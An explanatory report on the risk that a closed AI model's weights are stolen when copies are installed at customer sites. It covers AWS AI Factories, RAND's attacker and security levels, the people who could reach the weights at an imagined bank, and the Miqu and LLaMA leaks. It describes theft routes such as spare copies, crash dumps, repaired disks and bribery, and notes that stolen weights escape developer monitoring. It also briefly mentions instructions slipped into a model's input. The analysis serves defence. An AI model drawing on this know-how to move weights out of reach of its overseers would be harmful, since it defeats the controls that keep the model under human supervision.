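# Theft risk when copies of a closed AI model are installed at many customer sites

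## What does it mean to run a closed model on a customer's premises, and who offers it?

A closed AI model is one whose developer does not publish its weights, the numbers learned in training. Customers normally use such a model over the internet, by sending requests to a data center run by the developer or a cloud company. In an on-premises deployment, the model runs on machines inside the customer's own facility, regardless of who owns or operates the machines. A site is a facility that holds a usable copy of the weights, and a licensee is a customer entitled to run the model at one or more sites. A model's fleet is all the sites that hold copies of it.

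Until December 2026, Anthropic's Claude models ran only on servers that Anthropic or cloud providers operated, according to Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026). Moving them into customers' buildings matters for security because anyone who copies the weights from one site has the whole model. Even if a developer guards its own data centers well, a thief could copy the model from a bank's machine room, where other people hire the guards, vet the contractors and issue door badges.

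### What the weights are, and what a thief gains from them

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns them into lists of numbers and passes these through many layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds other learned numbers called biases, and passes the result on. Much of the vocabulary used here comes from a report on securing model weights by the American research organization RAND (2024), which counts the biases as part of the weights.

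Nearly all the expense of a model lies in training, which finds the right values for its weights. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both old models by now. Running a trained model is cheap by comparison, and RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief with the weights therefore avoids the training cost and needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan of how the layers fit together. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights because it is small enough for an engineer to memorize and take along when leaving.

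The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. When a customer uses a closed model over the internet, the developer can check who the customer is, screen requests and answers, keep logs and close the account. These controls depend on software around the model, and someone who runs the weights on other machines can leave that software out. The stolen model keeps any refusals it learned in training, but the thief can weaken them with further training. The developer cannot recall or correct the copy.

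A thief who copies the model's files leaves the originals in place, so the licensed model keeps answering requests as before, and a hardware inventory would find no disks missing. The developer learns of the theft only if somebody notices the copying or the model later turns up elsewhere.

RAND notes that the weights of frontier models (the most capable of their time) run to terabytes, which makes unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent. For illustration, a hypothetical model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. Sending a copy out of the building would take about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second, but only 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, and a person with a portable drive would not need the outside connection. The size therefore protects the weights only where somebody monitors the traffic and controls what people carry out. RAND also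 remarks that most advanced, persistent intruders go undiscovered for years, which is a reason not to treat a lack of reported intrusions at a site as evidence of safety.

RAND observes that once anyone can download a model, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value. A public leak from one site therefore makes it pointless to protect the copies at every other site. After a secret theft, protecting those copies still keeps the model from everyone except the thief.

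### Four arrangements

"On-premises" means only that the machines are at the customer's site. Deployments can still differ in who administers the machines, who holds the keys that decrypt the stored weights, and whether the machines are connected to the outside world. These three differences define four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who runs the machines | Who can hold the keys | Outside connection | Where the weights lie |
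|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access over the internet | Developer or cloud provider | Developer or cloud provider | Open to customers' requests | Data centers of the developer or provider |
| Provider-run hardware in the customer's building | Cloud provider | Provider or developer | Link to the provider for management | Customer's building |
| Customer-run hardware | Customer | Customer, or the developer, which releases them remotely | Usual, on the customer's terms | Customer's building |
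| Disconnected network | Customer, or provider staff on site | Someone or something on site | None | Customer's building |

Access over the internet already involves more than one company. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* describes two ways it sells Claude on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud arm. One is Anthropic's own platform, with AWS handling logins and billing. The other is Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for calling models from many developers, where AWS is the data processor. Only the staff of the developer and the cloud provider, and anyone who breaks into their systems, could reach the weights. Customers receive the model's answers but not its weights. The baseline for judging on-premises deployment is therefore a small number of professional operators with access to the weights.

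When a cloud provider installs and runs its own hardware in a customer's building, the provider's administrators still control the system, as they do in the cloud. But anyone who can get into the room can also reach the hardware, as with a server that the customer bought. That includes the customer's guards, electricians and cleaning contractors, who have no login, and anyone who bribes or impersonates them.

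Customer-run hardware removes that separation, because the same people have physical access and the administrator passwords. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* describes two ways to steal a model in this setting ("edge AI" means models that run on or near the place where the data arise, rather than in a central cloud). A thief can take the stored files together with their keys, or take the decrypted weights from a compromised process. Disk encryption protects the stored files if the keys are kept elsewhere, but it does not protect weights in use. Microsoft warns that a privileged host machine may be able to read those weights unless they are protected along the whole path through the processor and accelerator chip. The customer's system administrator is therefore a potential insider, a person with authorized access who could misuse it, even if nobody at the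 customer intends to.

Either kind of operator can run the model on an air-gapped network, meaning one with no outside connection. This hinders remote attackers and closes the easiest route for taking out two terabytes, but it also keeps the developer from monitoring the site remotely. Microsoft points out that a disconnected installation cannot depend on live attack detection, policy updates or remote revocation of permission. If the license lapses or the developer comes to distrust the site, only machinery already in the building can stop the model from running. The keys must also be usable in the building, because the machines cannot fetch them from outside. An air gap does not rule out digital attacks, since RAND lists digital access to air-gapped networks among its attack methods.

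### Claude and OpenAI models on AWS AI Factories

AWS announced at its re:Invent conference on December 2, 2026, that customers could run Claude in their own data centers through a product called AWS AI Factories. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are coming to the same product. AWS launched AI Factories in December 2025. Amazon's launch post, *New AWS AI Factories transform customers’ existing infrastructure into high-performance AI environments*, compares an installation to a private AWS Region (a Region is a group of data centers from which AWS serves its cloud customers). The customer provides floor space, power and a network connection, and AWS provides the chips (its own Trainium or Nvidia's), networking, storage and software.

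AWS says in its FAQ that it deploys and fully manages the installation on the customer's behalf, and that each installation serves a single customer or a "designated trusted community". *Claude on-premises* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the example of a community made up of several public authorities in one country. One site can therefore serve several organizations, so the number of customers may differ from the number of copies.

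Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* that the Claude models on offer are Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, with Fable in a limited number of regions. He ranks them among Anthropic's most advanced models. The evidence that OpenAI's models will run on customers' premises comes mainly from press reports and does not establish which models they are. In its own post about the conference, OpenAI promotes Astra and its cybersecurity models on Bedrock but does not mention AI Factories.

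AWS and Anthropic advertise where the customer's data stay but say much less about where the weights go. Wheatley reports that all inference, the running of a trained model on a request, takes place inside the customer's secure perimeter. The chips there need the weights in memory to do this, so the weights must be in the building, in usable form, at least while the model runs. This does not establish whether a lasting copy is also stored on disk there, which affects what a thief could take from a machine that is switched off. HeadTopics' *AWSがAnthropicやOpenAIのAIモデルをオンプレミスで提供開始、自社のデータセンター内で最先端AIを実行可能に* (2026), which summarizes an article by the Japanese outlet Gigazine on Anthropic's system diagram, places the automated safety checks in the customer's data center too, while management and software updates pass through an AWS Region outside.

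The main gap in the public account is who controls the decryption keys and what happens to them when a contract ends. AWS's *AI Factories* describes Nitro, the company's hardware and firmware for isolating workloads, as designed so that nobody, including AWS, can access a customer's sensitive work, and AWS promises "zero operator access" for the new version, Nitro v7. This addresses the customer's concern that AWS or Anthropic might read its prompts, but it does not automatically cover Anthropic's concern that somebody in the customer's building might read the weights. There are signs that the hardware is meant to address both concerns. Infobae, citing the technology site TechCrunch, lists Nitro v7 among the reasons Anthropic agreed to let Claude run outside its own environments, and Clubic's *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (2026) reports Amazon's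 assurance that it meets security requirements set by Anthropic, but neither statement resolves the questions about the keys.

Customers want to run closed models on their own premises because law or professional duty restricts where they can keep their data. Akbank, a Turkish bank, told Amazon that local rules require the bank to keep its systems and data in the country. Forlex, a Brazilian legal software company, cited law firms' duties of confidentiality. Petrobras, the Brazilian state oil company, is still weighing feasibility, cost and its own requirements for digital sovereignty.

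It is unclear how many customer sites already run a closed model. Wheatley reports that Akbank uses Claude on-premises for customer support and risk management, whereas Infobae and Clubic describe the bank as interested. The number of such sites may well be very small at the end of 2026, which makes this a convenient time to settle the rules for adding more.

Cornelißen criticizes the product for leaving the customer dependent on AWS and Anthropic, which is a fair objection for a bank or ministry that wants sovereignty. The same dependence is also a safeguard against theft, because a supplier that administers the machines, delivers the updates and stays connected to the site has some chance of noticing that something is wrong. A product that gives the customer more independence leaves the developer less able to monitor its own weights.

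### Google, Cohere and Mistral

Google offered closed models on customers' premises before AWS did. In April 2025, it announced that its Gemini models would come to Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud that runs on hardware in the customer's facility. Google sells this system in connected and air-gapped forms, with the air-gapped form aimed at governments and others with classified or tightly regulated data. Running a leading developer's model on a disconnected system at a customer's site is therefore a commercial product.

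Cohere, a Canadian developer, and Mistral, a French one, have made private installation a large part of their appeal to businesses. Both let customers run models on infrastructure they choose, which is closer to the customer-run arrangement than AI Factories is. When Mistral introduced its Medium 3 model in May 2025 without publishing the weights, it said customers could host the model themselves on as few as four graphics processors. Hardware on that scale fits in a single server that an ordinary company can own and its administrators can open.

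Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, and Cohere has released several of its own for non-commercial use. A thief at a customer's site gains nothing by stealing weights that anyone may download, although the developer may still lose license fees to companies that ignore the terms. This report is concerned with models whose weights the developer has not published.

### RAND's scales of attackers and protection

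How secure a site is depends on who is attacking it. A locked server room will stop a curious visitor but hardly slow down an intelligence service. RAND's 2024 report has two scales for this. Operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, ranks attacks by the people, time, money and prior access behind them. Security levels, from SL1 to SL5, rank protection by the strongest category of attack that a system can likely stop.

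| Attack category | Rough size of the operation | Level that likely stops it |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
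| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The categories are points on a continuum, and each includes all the capabilities of those below it. RAND warns that the titles are only intuitive examples and that the fuller descriptions take precedence. This matters most for OC3, which covers hackers, terrorists and disgruntled employees. An employee has far less money than a crime syndicate but may not need as much, because a badge already gives them physical access.

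RAND based the security levels on what different attackers can do. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, listed 38 methods of attack, and had experts estimate from 1 to 5 how feasible each method is for each category of attacker. They counted any score above 1 as feasible and assigned defenses against each method to the lowest security level whose matching attackers could feasibly use that method. They then adjusted the levels after further rounds of consultation, for instance to provide a second layer of defense in case the first failed.

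The levels thus rest on informed judgment rather than a count of thefts. The experts agreed much more closely about attackers up to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, so a claim that a site meets SL2 is better supported than a claim that it meets SL4. The levels also do not translate directly into probabilities. "Likely stops" does not specify an annual rate, and the feasibility scores describe a single operation against an average technology company with only basic protection.

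RAND addressed its recommendations to AI developers, but it lists on-premises deployment among the five environments in which models need protection. A developer that reaches SL3 in its own data centers cannot extend that rating to a copy in a customer's rack, because the building, the staff and often the network are different. Amazon says it meets Anthropic's requirements, according to Clubic, but does not give a level on RAND's scale, so outsiders cannot tell whether the requirements are meant to stop a burglar or a foreign intelligence service.

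RAND's analysis mostly assumes that a state attacker is a foreign government stealing in secret, which fits a customer's site less well than the developer's headquarters. RAND adds that organizations will find it significantly harder to secure their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations on their own soil. A developer with a few data centers at home has to assess this risk for only one country, but a developer with copies in many countries has to assess it for each one. The government best placed to take the weights may be the one whose data rules led the developer to install a copy in that country.

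## What does each customer site add to the ways the weights can be stolen?

Installing a model at a customer's site adds a place to steal it from, usually without removing any others. Besides on-premises deployment, RAND lists four environments in which models need protection: training, research, the developer's internal use and public access over the internet. A developer that starts installing its model at customers' sites normally keeps all four, so a thief can still attack its headquarters.

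In its September 2026 account of customer-owned machines, Microsoft describes the risk as shared, since the provider's model runs on the customer's infrastructure and the customer has to protect it there. The customer also takes on much of the work of vouching for the system, which in a cloud is divided among the separate companies that own the hardware, the platform and the weights. Microsoft advises organizations to list their sensitive assets, the software that can reach each one and the party responsible for each decision to release it. For the weights, this means tracking each copy from delivery to disposal.

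### The life of one copy

The developer or cloud provider delivers the weights over a network or, if the site has no outside connection, on hand-carried drives. Under RAND's SL2 benchmark, unencrypted weights never travel over public channels, so couriers and network operators should handle only encrypted files. The developer can confirm that the files arrived intact, but not that nobody copied them on the way. A thief can't use a copy without the key, but can keep it and wait for a chance to get the key.

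Once the files are on the site's disks, the storage administrators can reach them, and so can anyone who takes over an administrator's account. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends keeping weights on secure servers rather than local devices, encrypting them and restricting access by role. A developer can enforce these rules and search for stray copies on its own network, but only the customer or the company that runs its machines can search the customer's network.

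To answer requests, the machines decrypt the weights and load them into the memory of accelerators, the chips that do most of the model's arithmetic. The weights may pass through the host computer on the way. Microsoft warns that this path depends on components that ordinary application security does not cover. These include the accelerators' drivers (the software that controls them) and direct memory access, which lets a device read memory without involving the processor. Either could give the host's administrators access to the decrypted weights.

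The developer cannot watch the room where the model runs. It may receive logs over a network connection, but they come from machines that someone else controls. Microsoft suggests treating the release of weights as a renewable lease, under which the site must keep proving that its software matches an approved state and loses permission if it does not. This check may not detect someone opening a server cabinet, a problem Microsoft leaves to physical controls.

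Each new version of the model requires another delivery, and the customer may keep the old version on disk as a fallback. Whoever runs the machines also has to install security patches for the surrounding software. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows seven days to install critical patches on production systems, a deadline that may be hard to meet under a bank's procedures for changing live systems. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a patch for the flaw came out. A developer can check the patches on its own machines, but at a disconnected site it has to rely on what the customer reports or send an inspector.

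Backup systems copy whatever is on the disks they cover, including the weights unless somebody excludes them. The backup may go to another building that has different administrators and is perhaps run by a different company. If that building also holds the decryption keys, it counts as a second site, even if the license mentions only one.

Technicians from the manufacturer or a maintenance firm often repair failed servers. When they replace a faulty disk, they may take away the old one, which keeps its contents without power. A software crash can also leave a copy of the weights on disk. The operating system may save a crashed program's memory so that engineers can find the fault, and if the program was running a model, that memory can contain decrypted weights. The developer is unlikely to hear about a routine repair or a crash file.

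At the end of the contract, someone has to destroy every copy. RAND cites several companies that discarded hard drives without properly destroying the data, and describes discarded storage as an easy, low-risk source for attackers. The licensee can certify that it erased the disks it knows about, but neither it nor the developer can prove that nobody made another copy.

### Which attacks a new site multiplies

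RAND groups its 38 attack methods into nine categories. It does not say how an additional site affects each category, but the location of the attacks allows a rough sorting.

| RAND's category | Methods | Effect of a new customer site |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Multiplies: more machines, patched on the customer's schedule |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Multiplies: more passwords, and more people to deceive |
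| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Multiplies if the customer uses its own system; otherwise little change |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | Multiplies: more settings to get wrong, more spare copies, more alternative logins |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Mixed: the software that runs the model is in more places, but attacks through a public interface may decline |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Multiplies: more rooms and cables to eavesdrop on |
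| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Multiplies: another building |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Multiplies for the customer's own suppliers; little change for suppliers that all sites share |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Multiplies: more people to bribe or threaten, and another organization to pressure |

Every customer site adds people whom attackers can deceive, bribe or extort to gain access, and the feasibility scores behind RAND's security levels suggest that these methods can be easy. The scores rise in steps of 20 percentage points, from 1 for a chance of success of up to 20 percent to 5 for a chance above 80 percent. Social engineering (deceiving people into giving access) scores 3 even for amateurs (OC1) and 5 from OC3 upward. Bribery and extortion each score 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3.

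However, these scores can't be used to calculate the risk at a real site. RAND assumes only basic protection, which many banks and ministries will exceed, and counts an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remain.

Criminals have reached companies' computers through contractors and physical access to buildings before. RAND cites attackers who posed as overnight janitors at the Sumitomo Mitsui bank in London and installed devices to record keystrokes, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Other attackers reached the network of the American retailer Target through its heating and ventilation contractor. In Chicago, robbers incapacitated the guard at a data center and took server equipment, in the fourth break-in there in two years. These criminals were not looking for AI models, and the Chicago robbers may have wanted only the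 hardware, but a thief who takes a server could unknowingly take the model weights stored on it.

Mistakes can expose as much data as a deliberate attack. RAND recounts that in 2023 Microsoft accidentally revealed 38 terabytes of confidential data because an access token gave more permissions than intended. That is 19 times the size of the hypothetical two-terabyte model described earlier. Disconnecting a site reduces this danger, but one expert told RAND that classified networks meant to be isolated had unintended communication with the outside about 300 times a year. Each new site has its own settings, which somebody must get right and keep right after every repair and update.

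A new site barely changes the risk of theft from the developer's own systems. A spy among the developer's researchers doesn't need access to a customer's servers, and better security there won't stop him. But deliveries to customers may increase the risk slightly. At SL3, RAND expects a developer to watch for unusual surges in outgoing data, and regular deliveries make very large outgoing transfers normal. An illicit transfer might then be easier to disguise, unless the developer sends all deliveries through a separate, closely supervised channel.

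On-premises deployment could reduce attacks through a public interface if the developer offers the model only to a few known licensees, because strangers could not send it requests. Anyone with an account on a public model can use its answers to train an imitation (distillation) or to try to work out the model's actual weights (model extraction). Researchers have used extraction to recover one part of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrices, which convert between tokens and lists of numbers. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about whether extracting a whole model is very easy or obviously infeasible.

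The reduction disappears if the developer also sells the same model over the internet, as Anthropic does with Claude. A dishonest licensee may also find distillation easier on its own premises, where the developer is less able to see millions of suspicious requests or close the account. Malicious requests are a further risk if the model can run code or use other software. Microsoft tells customers to assume that attackers will slip instructions into the text a model reads, and notes that the model, the customer's data and the credentials may share an environment. It recommends separate software that decides which of the model's proposed actions to allow. This limits the damage from a manipulated model but does not stop an administrator from copying the weights.

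### Spare copies

The method RAND calls "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" fits customer sites most closely. Someone may make such a copy deliberately, as a backup or for a team's own work, without the security staff knowing about it or protecting it properly. Other copies are leftovers that somebody meant to delete. The method scores 2 for OC1 and OC2, 3 for OC3, and 5 for OC4 and OC5. Some amateurs could therefore steal the weights this way, though they have almost no chance of breaking the encryption on the main copy.

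RAND's first example is a 2006 burglary at the home of an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). RAND says the stolen laptop held personal data on 17.5 million people. But according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Issues Related to the Loss of VA Information*, the laptop held no VA data, and the records, which covered about 26 million living veterans, were probably on an external hard drive that the burglar also took. The employee had loaded them onto the drive for a project he began in 2003, and he could not recall working on it in 2006.

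The burglar never had to get past the controls on the department's data system, because an employee had taken the data without authorization. According to the VA Office of Inspector General, the head of the department did not hear of the theft for almost two weeks. The Los Angeles Times' *Report Faults VA on Stolen Laptop* says the FBI determined that nobody had accessed the data. A developer could not count on similar reassurance, because a thief who sends weights out over a network leaves investigators no stolen drive to recover and examine.

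Uber's loss of customer records is closer to what might happen to a model at a business. Chilson (2018), in *A Lesson from Uber*, says the company's cloud storage held full and partial backups of its user and driver databases. The FTC, the American consumer protection agency that brought the case, says intruders reached this poorly secured storage through Uber's software development environment. The agency's complaint, as summarized in JD Supra's *Don’t be a Dummy*, describes unencrypted files with more than 25 million names and email addresses and 600,000 names with driver's license numbers. The FTC observes that companies tend to focus on the systems their customers use and neglect those where they build and test software.

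Software testers can replace real customer records with invented ones, but they need a model's real weights to test how well it answers. A careful bank that tests each update before using it may therefore keep a second complete copy of the model, of the sort RAND warns about, on its test system, where more people have accounts and the rules are looser.

Customers who control their own machines may also change the model. They can store each weight with fewer bits to run the model on cheaper hardware, and RAND notes that models with four-bit weights still perform decently. The hypothetical model with one trillion weights would shrink from two terabytes to 500 gigabytes, so sending it out of the building would take a quarter of the time. A version the customer has trained further on its own documents may be even more sensitive, because it could reveal something about those documents as well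 as the developer's work. An inventory that lists only the files the developer delivered would miss both versions.

RAND's benchmarks limit who can make spare copies of the weights. At SL2, the organization either prevents unauthorized copies or regularly searches for them. At SL3, the weights stay in a small number of centrally managed places, no more than 20 people can copy them, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy. A developer can apply these rules within its own company and write them into a customer's contract, but it then depends on the customer to make its staff, backup software and test procedures comply.

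### Counting the people at one bank

An imaginary bank shows how quickly the number of people grows. It runs a closed model on its own servers in rented data center space. An integrator, a firm that installs and connects systems from different suppliers, set up the model and still administers it remotely. Another firm maintains the hardware. The numbers in the table are illustrative assumptions.

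| Group | Employer | Assumed number | Path to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| System administrators | Bank | 6 | Full control of the host machines |
| Storage and backup administrators | Bank | 4 | Encrypted files |
| Key custodians | Bank | 3 | Decryption keys |
| Application engineers | Bank | 12 | Limited accounts on the servers |
| Remote administrators | Integrator | 8 | Full control of the host machines |
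| Guards and technicians | Data center | 25 | Access to the room |
| Cleaners, electricians and cooling engineers | Data center's contractors | 15 | Access to the room |
| Repair technicians | Maintenance firm | 10 | Access to the room and the opened machines |

In total, 83 people have some path to the weights, and only 25 of them work for the bank. The developer's contract is with the bank, so the developer may never learn the names of the other 58. If a fifth of the 83 leave and are replaced each year, about 133 people will have had some path to the weights over three years. Former employees still add to the risk if nobody closed their accounts or if they left with a copy.

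Some of these people could steal the weights more easily than others. Each of the 14 administrators with full control could copy usable weights alone if the host machines can read them. A storage administrator has the files but needs a key, and would have to get help from a key custodian or deceive one. The 12 engineers would first have to get around the limits on their accounts. Most of the 50 people with only physical access would need technical skill or an accomplice, although the technicians may well have the skill. RAND noted in 2024 that the protected modes of accelerators did not yet guard against physical attack.

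SL3 allows at most 20 people across a developer's whole organization to copy the weights. The bank's 14 administrators would use up most of that allowance, and two such banks would exceed it even without the developer's own staff. The integrator is also a problem, because RAND's SL3 benchmark gives no third-party service access to the weights. To meet SL3, a developer would have to redesign this deployment so that administrators can run the machines without being able to read the weights.

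If a cloud provider ran the hardware instead, as AWS does in its AI Factories, its own administrators would replace those 14. Some of them may already look after the model in the cloud, in which case the site would add few new administrators. The 50 people with only physical access would remain unless the provider also changed who may enter the room.

### Why ten servers are not ten sites

Extra servers at one site add far less theft risk than the same number of extra customers would. Ten servers in one room, run by one team of administrators, share passwords, guards, cleaners and a patch schedule. An attacker who steals an administrator's password can probably reach all ten, but gains almost nothing from reaching more than one, because each copy contains the whole model. The extra servers still add some risk, for example because there are more disks to repair and discard.

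It is better to count the separate opportunities an attacker has. The table compares four ways to arrange ten servers that each hold a full copy of the same model.

| Arrangement of ten servers | Teams of administrators to target | Buildings to target |
|---|---|---|
| One room at one bank | 1 | 1 |
| One bank's main and recovery data centers | 1 | 2 |
| Ten customers, each with its own team | 10 | 10 |
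| Ten customers, all administered by one integrator | 1 | 10 |

The same ten copies can thus count as one exposure or ten, and the count can differ by type of attack. A bank with a recovery data center must protect two buildings from burglars but only one set of administrators from deception. The bank has two sites under the definition used here, because each building can hold a usable copy, but the sites are far from independent.

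The risk is harder to judge when ten customers share an integrator. There are fewer teams to attack, and a specialist integrator may protect its accounts better than ten separate customers would. But an attacker has more reason to spend money on that one team, and a single mistake by the integrator can affect every site. Maintenance firms create similar links between sites. If the imaginary firm's ten technicians serve five banks, adding up the banks' lists would count each technician five times, but a thief who bribes one of them could choose whichever bank makes it easiest to take a disk.

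A developer can use its own records to count the copies it has delivered. To count the separate exposures, it also needs to know which integrators, data centers and maintenance firms its customers share, and customers may prefer to keep that confidential.

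## What have past leaks shown about copies held by outsiders?

At least two developers have shared weights with a limited group of outsiders and then had them leak. Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023, soon after Meta offered it to approved researchers. A Mistral model leaked in January 2024, and the company's chief executive blamed a customer's employee. The Mistral leak is the closer parallel to on-premises deployment because the files came from a business that had Mistral's permission to hold them.

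### A customer's employee leaks a Mistral model

On or about January 28, 2024, an anonymous user called miqudev posted *miqu-1-70b* on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. VentureBeat reports that a link to the files appeared the same day on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The upload did not credit a developer, but its description listed the same format for requests that Mistral's models use. People who tried the model found it came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on a test called EQ-Bench. Some guessed that "miqu" was short for "Mistral quantized" (quantizing a model means storing each weight with fewer bits).

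These clues pointed to Mistral but did not explain how the files had got out. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, some people suspected a publicity stunt, since Mistral had released an earlier model by putting a torrent online. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked version of an old model. A watermark is a hidden mark that can help trace a copy, but in the statement quoted by VentureBeat, Mensch did not say whether it led Mistral to the customer.

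Mistral had built the model in a hurry, by retraining Meta's Llama 2, to start working with a few selected customers. Mensch said that the company had distributed it "quite openly" and had made good progress since. The leak therefore involved an outdated model that Mistral had not guarded closely. A customer might treat a developer's best model more carefully, especially if the contract required it.

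The upload contained three versions of the model, of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes. If "70b" in the name stands for 70 billion weights, the model would fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so quantization had cut even the largest version to about a third of that size. Sending 48.8 gigabytes at 100 megabits per second takes about 65 minutes, compared with 44 hours for the hypothetical two-terabyte model. The file would also fit on a cheap USB stick. A safeguard against unusually large transfers could easily miss a file of this size.

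The stolen copy remained useful despite quantization. Users soon converted the files back to a 16-bit format, which makes further training easier but does not restore the lost precision. One user claimed to run the model on a rented server for $30 a month, with short requests taking less than a minute.

In *Might consider attribution*, Mensch proposed an edit to the model's description on Hugging Face. His only complaint was the one in the title, and Mistral did not try to have the files removed. The three files were still on the site about ten months after the upload.

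### Why nobody could recall the copies

Even if Mistral had demanded that Hugging Face remove the model, it would have been too late. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Ethical issue(s)*, one user asked for the model to be removed out of respect for Mistral's work. Another promised to upload it again if that happened, and a third said he was already sharing it by torrent. In a torrent, downloaders send pieces of the file to each other, so there is no central server to shut down. Hugging Face could have made the model harder to find, but the copies on other people's machines would have kept working.

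People also built new models from the leaked one. A hobbyist called wolfram published *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, a larger model made by interleaving the leaked model's layers with themselves. In the description, wolfram admits that the model contains leaked weights and claims that nobody can own the copyright in weights that a machine produced. A court might disagree, but to suppress the leak, Mistral would still have had to pursue everyone who held a copy or a derivative, in whatever country they lived.

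Wolfram's model was still available in August 2026, two and a half years after the leak, but it had only 28 downloads in the preceding month. Interest in a leaked model fades as better ones appear, which limits the developer's commercial loss. Fading interest is less reassuring if the developer kept the model closed to prevent misuse. A model that can find flaws in hospital software can still do so after better models appear, though hospitals may have fixed some of the flaws by then.

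### LLaMA and the limits of vetting

Meta released LLaMA in February 2023. CyberScoop reports that Meta gave the model and its weights only to selected researchers and decided on each request individually. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* says government officials and members of civil society could also get access. Within weeks, a 4chan user had posted a torrent of the model. Vice described the leak as the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had become public.

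In June 2023, the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) wrote to ask Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, how the company had assessed the risk beforehand and what it had done to prevent abuse, but by then neither Meta nor the senators could restore the original restrictions.

| | Mistral's model | Meta's LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | A few selected customers | Researchers, officials and members of civil society |
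| Vetting | Mistral chose its early-access customers | Meta approved people case by case |
| Source of the leak | A customer's employee, according to Mensch | The 4chan post does not establish who first passed on the files |
| Developer's stake in secrecy | Low: an old model, already superseded | Limited: Meta wanted outsiders to study the model |

Meta's approval process could establish who an applicant was and why they wanted the model, but it could not stop an approved applicant, or a colleague with access to the same computer, from copying the files afterwards. Mistral had a short list of reputable customers, far fewer recipients than Meta had, but this did not prevent a leak. A customer that is a company may have many employees, and any one of them with access could leak the model.

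Neither experience applies directly to a current frontier model in a bank. The bank's supplier has more to lose than Mistral or Meta had, and would presumably encrypt the weights and restrict who can handle them, which should make a casual leak less likely. But a frontier model is worth stealing for criminals and intelligence services that would not have bothered with an old Mistral model, so the bank faces more capable thieves than an enthusiastic employee.

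### Unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview

In a more recent incident, a group reportedly used a restricted model without authorization, but there is no evidence that anyone took the weights. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the group had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies because of the model's cybersecurity abilities. The group had reportedly used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's environment.

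David Lindner, chief information security officer at the security company Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access, and that this made a leak nearly inevitable. That number is plausible. If each company had 83 people near the model, like the imaginary bank described earlier, the total would be 3,320. But most people who can send requests to a model cannot copy its weights, so an incident like this is better evidence of access spreading beyond approved companies than of weights spreading.

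### Third parties and insiders in other data breaches

Few leaks of weights are known. Figures on data breaches in general are more plentiful, but they may be a poor guide to the risk. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study by the American telecommunications company, covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Third parties were involved in 48 percent of them, up from 30 percent a year earlier, and insiders in 12 percent, down from 18 percent.

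Both figures cover more than their names suggest. Verizon counts a breach as involving a third party if attackers exploited a flaw in a vendor's software, broke into a vendor that stored the victim's data, or used a vendor's connection to reach the victim. Theft of weights from a customer's site most resembles the second case, because the customer, like the vendor, holds another company's data. The 48 percent also includes ordinary attacks on unpatched software, which have little to do with entrusting data to another company.

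The insider figure includes honest mistakes, such as sending a file to the wrong person. Deliberate misuse of access accounts for just under 4 percent of breaches. Verizon gives convenience as the motive in 60 percent of these misuse breaches, for example when employees email company data to a personal account to work at home. Money was a motive in 33 percent and espionage in 4 percent. If Mensch was right, the person who leaked Mistral's model acted out of enthusiasm. A developer that worries only about spies and bribes would overlook people who break the rules without meaning much harm.

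Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) gives separate figures for several industries whose members might want a model on their premises.

| Industry | Breaches involving a third party | Breaches involving insiders |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | 48% | 12% |
| Education | 40% | 22% |
| Finance and insurance | 34% | 12% |
| Healthcare | 32% | 19% |
| Manufacturing | 61% | 5% |

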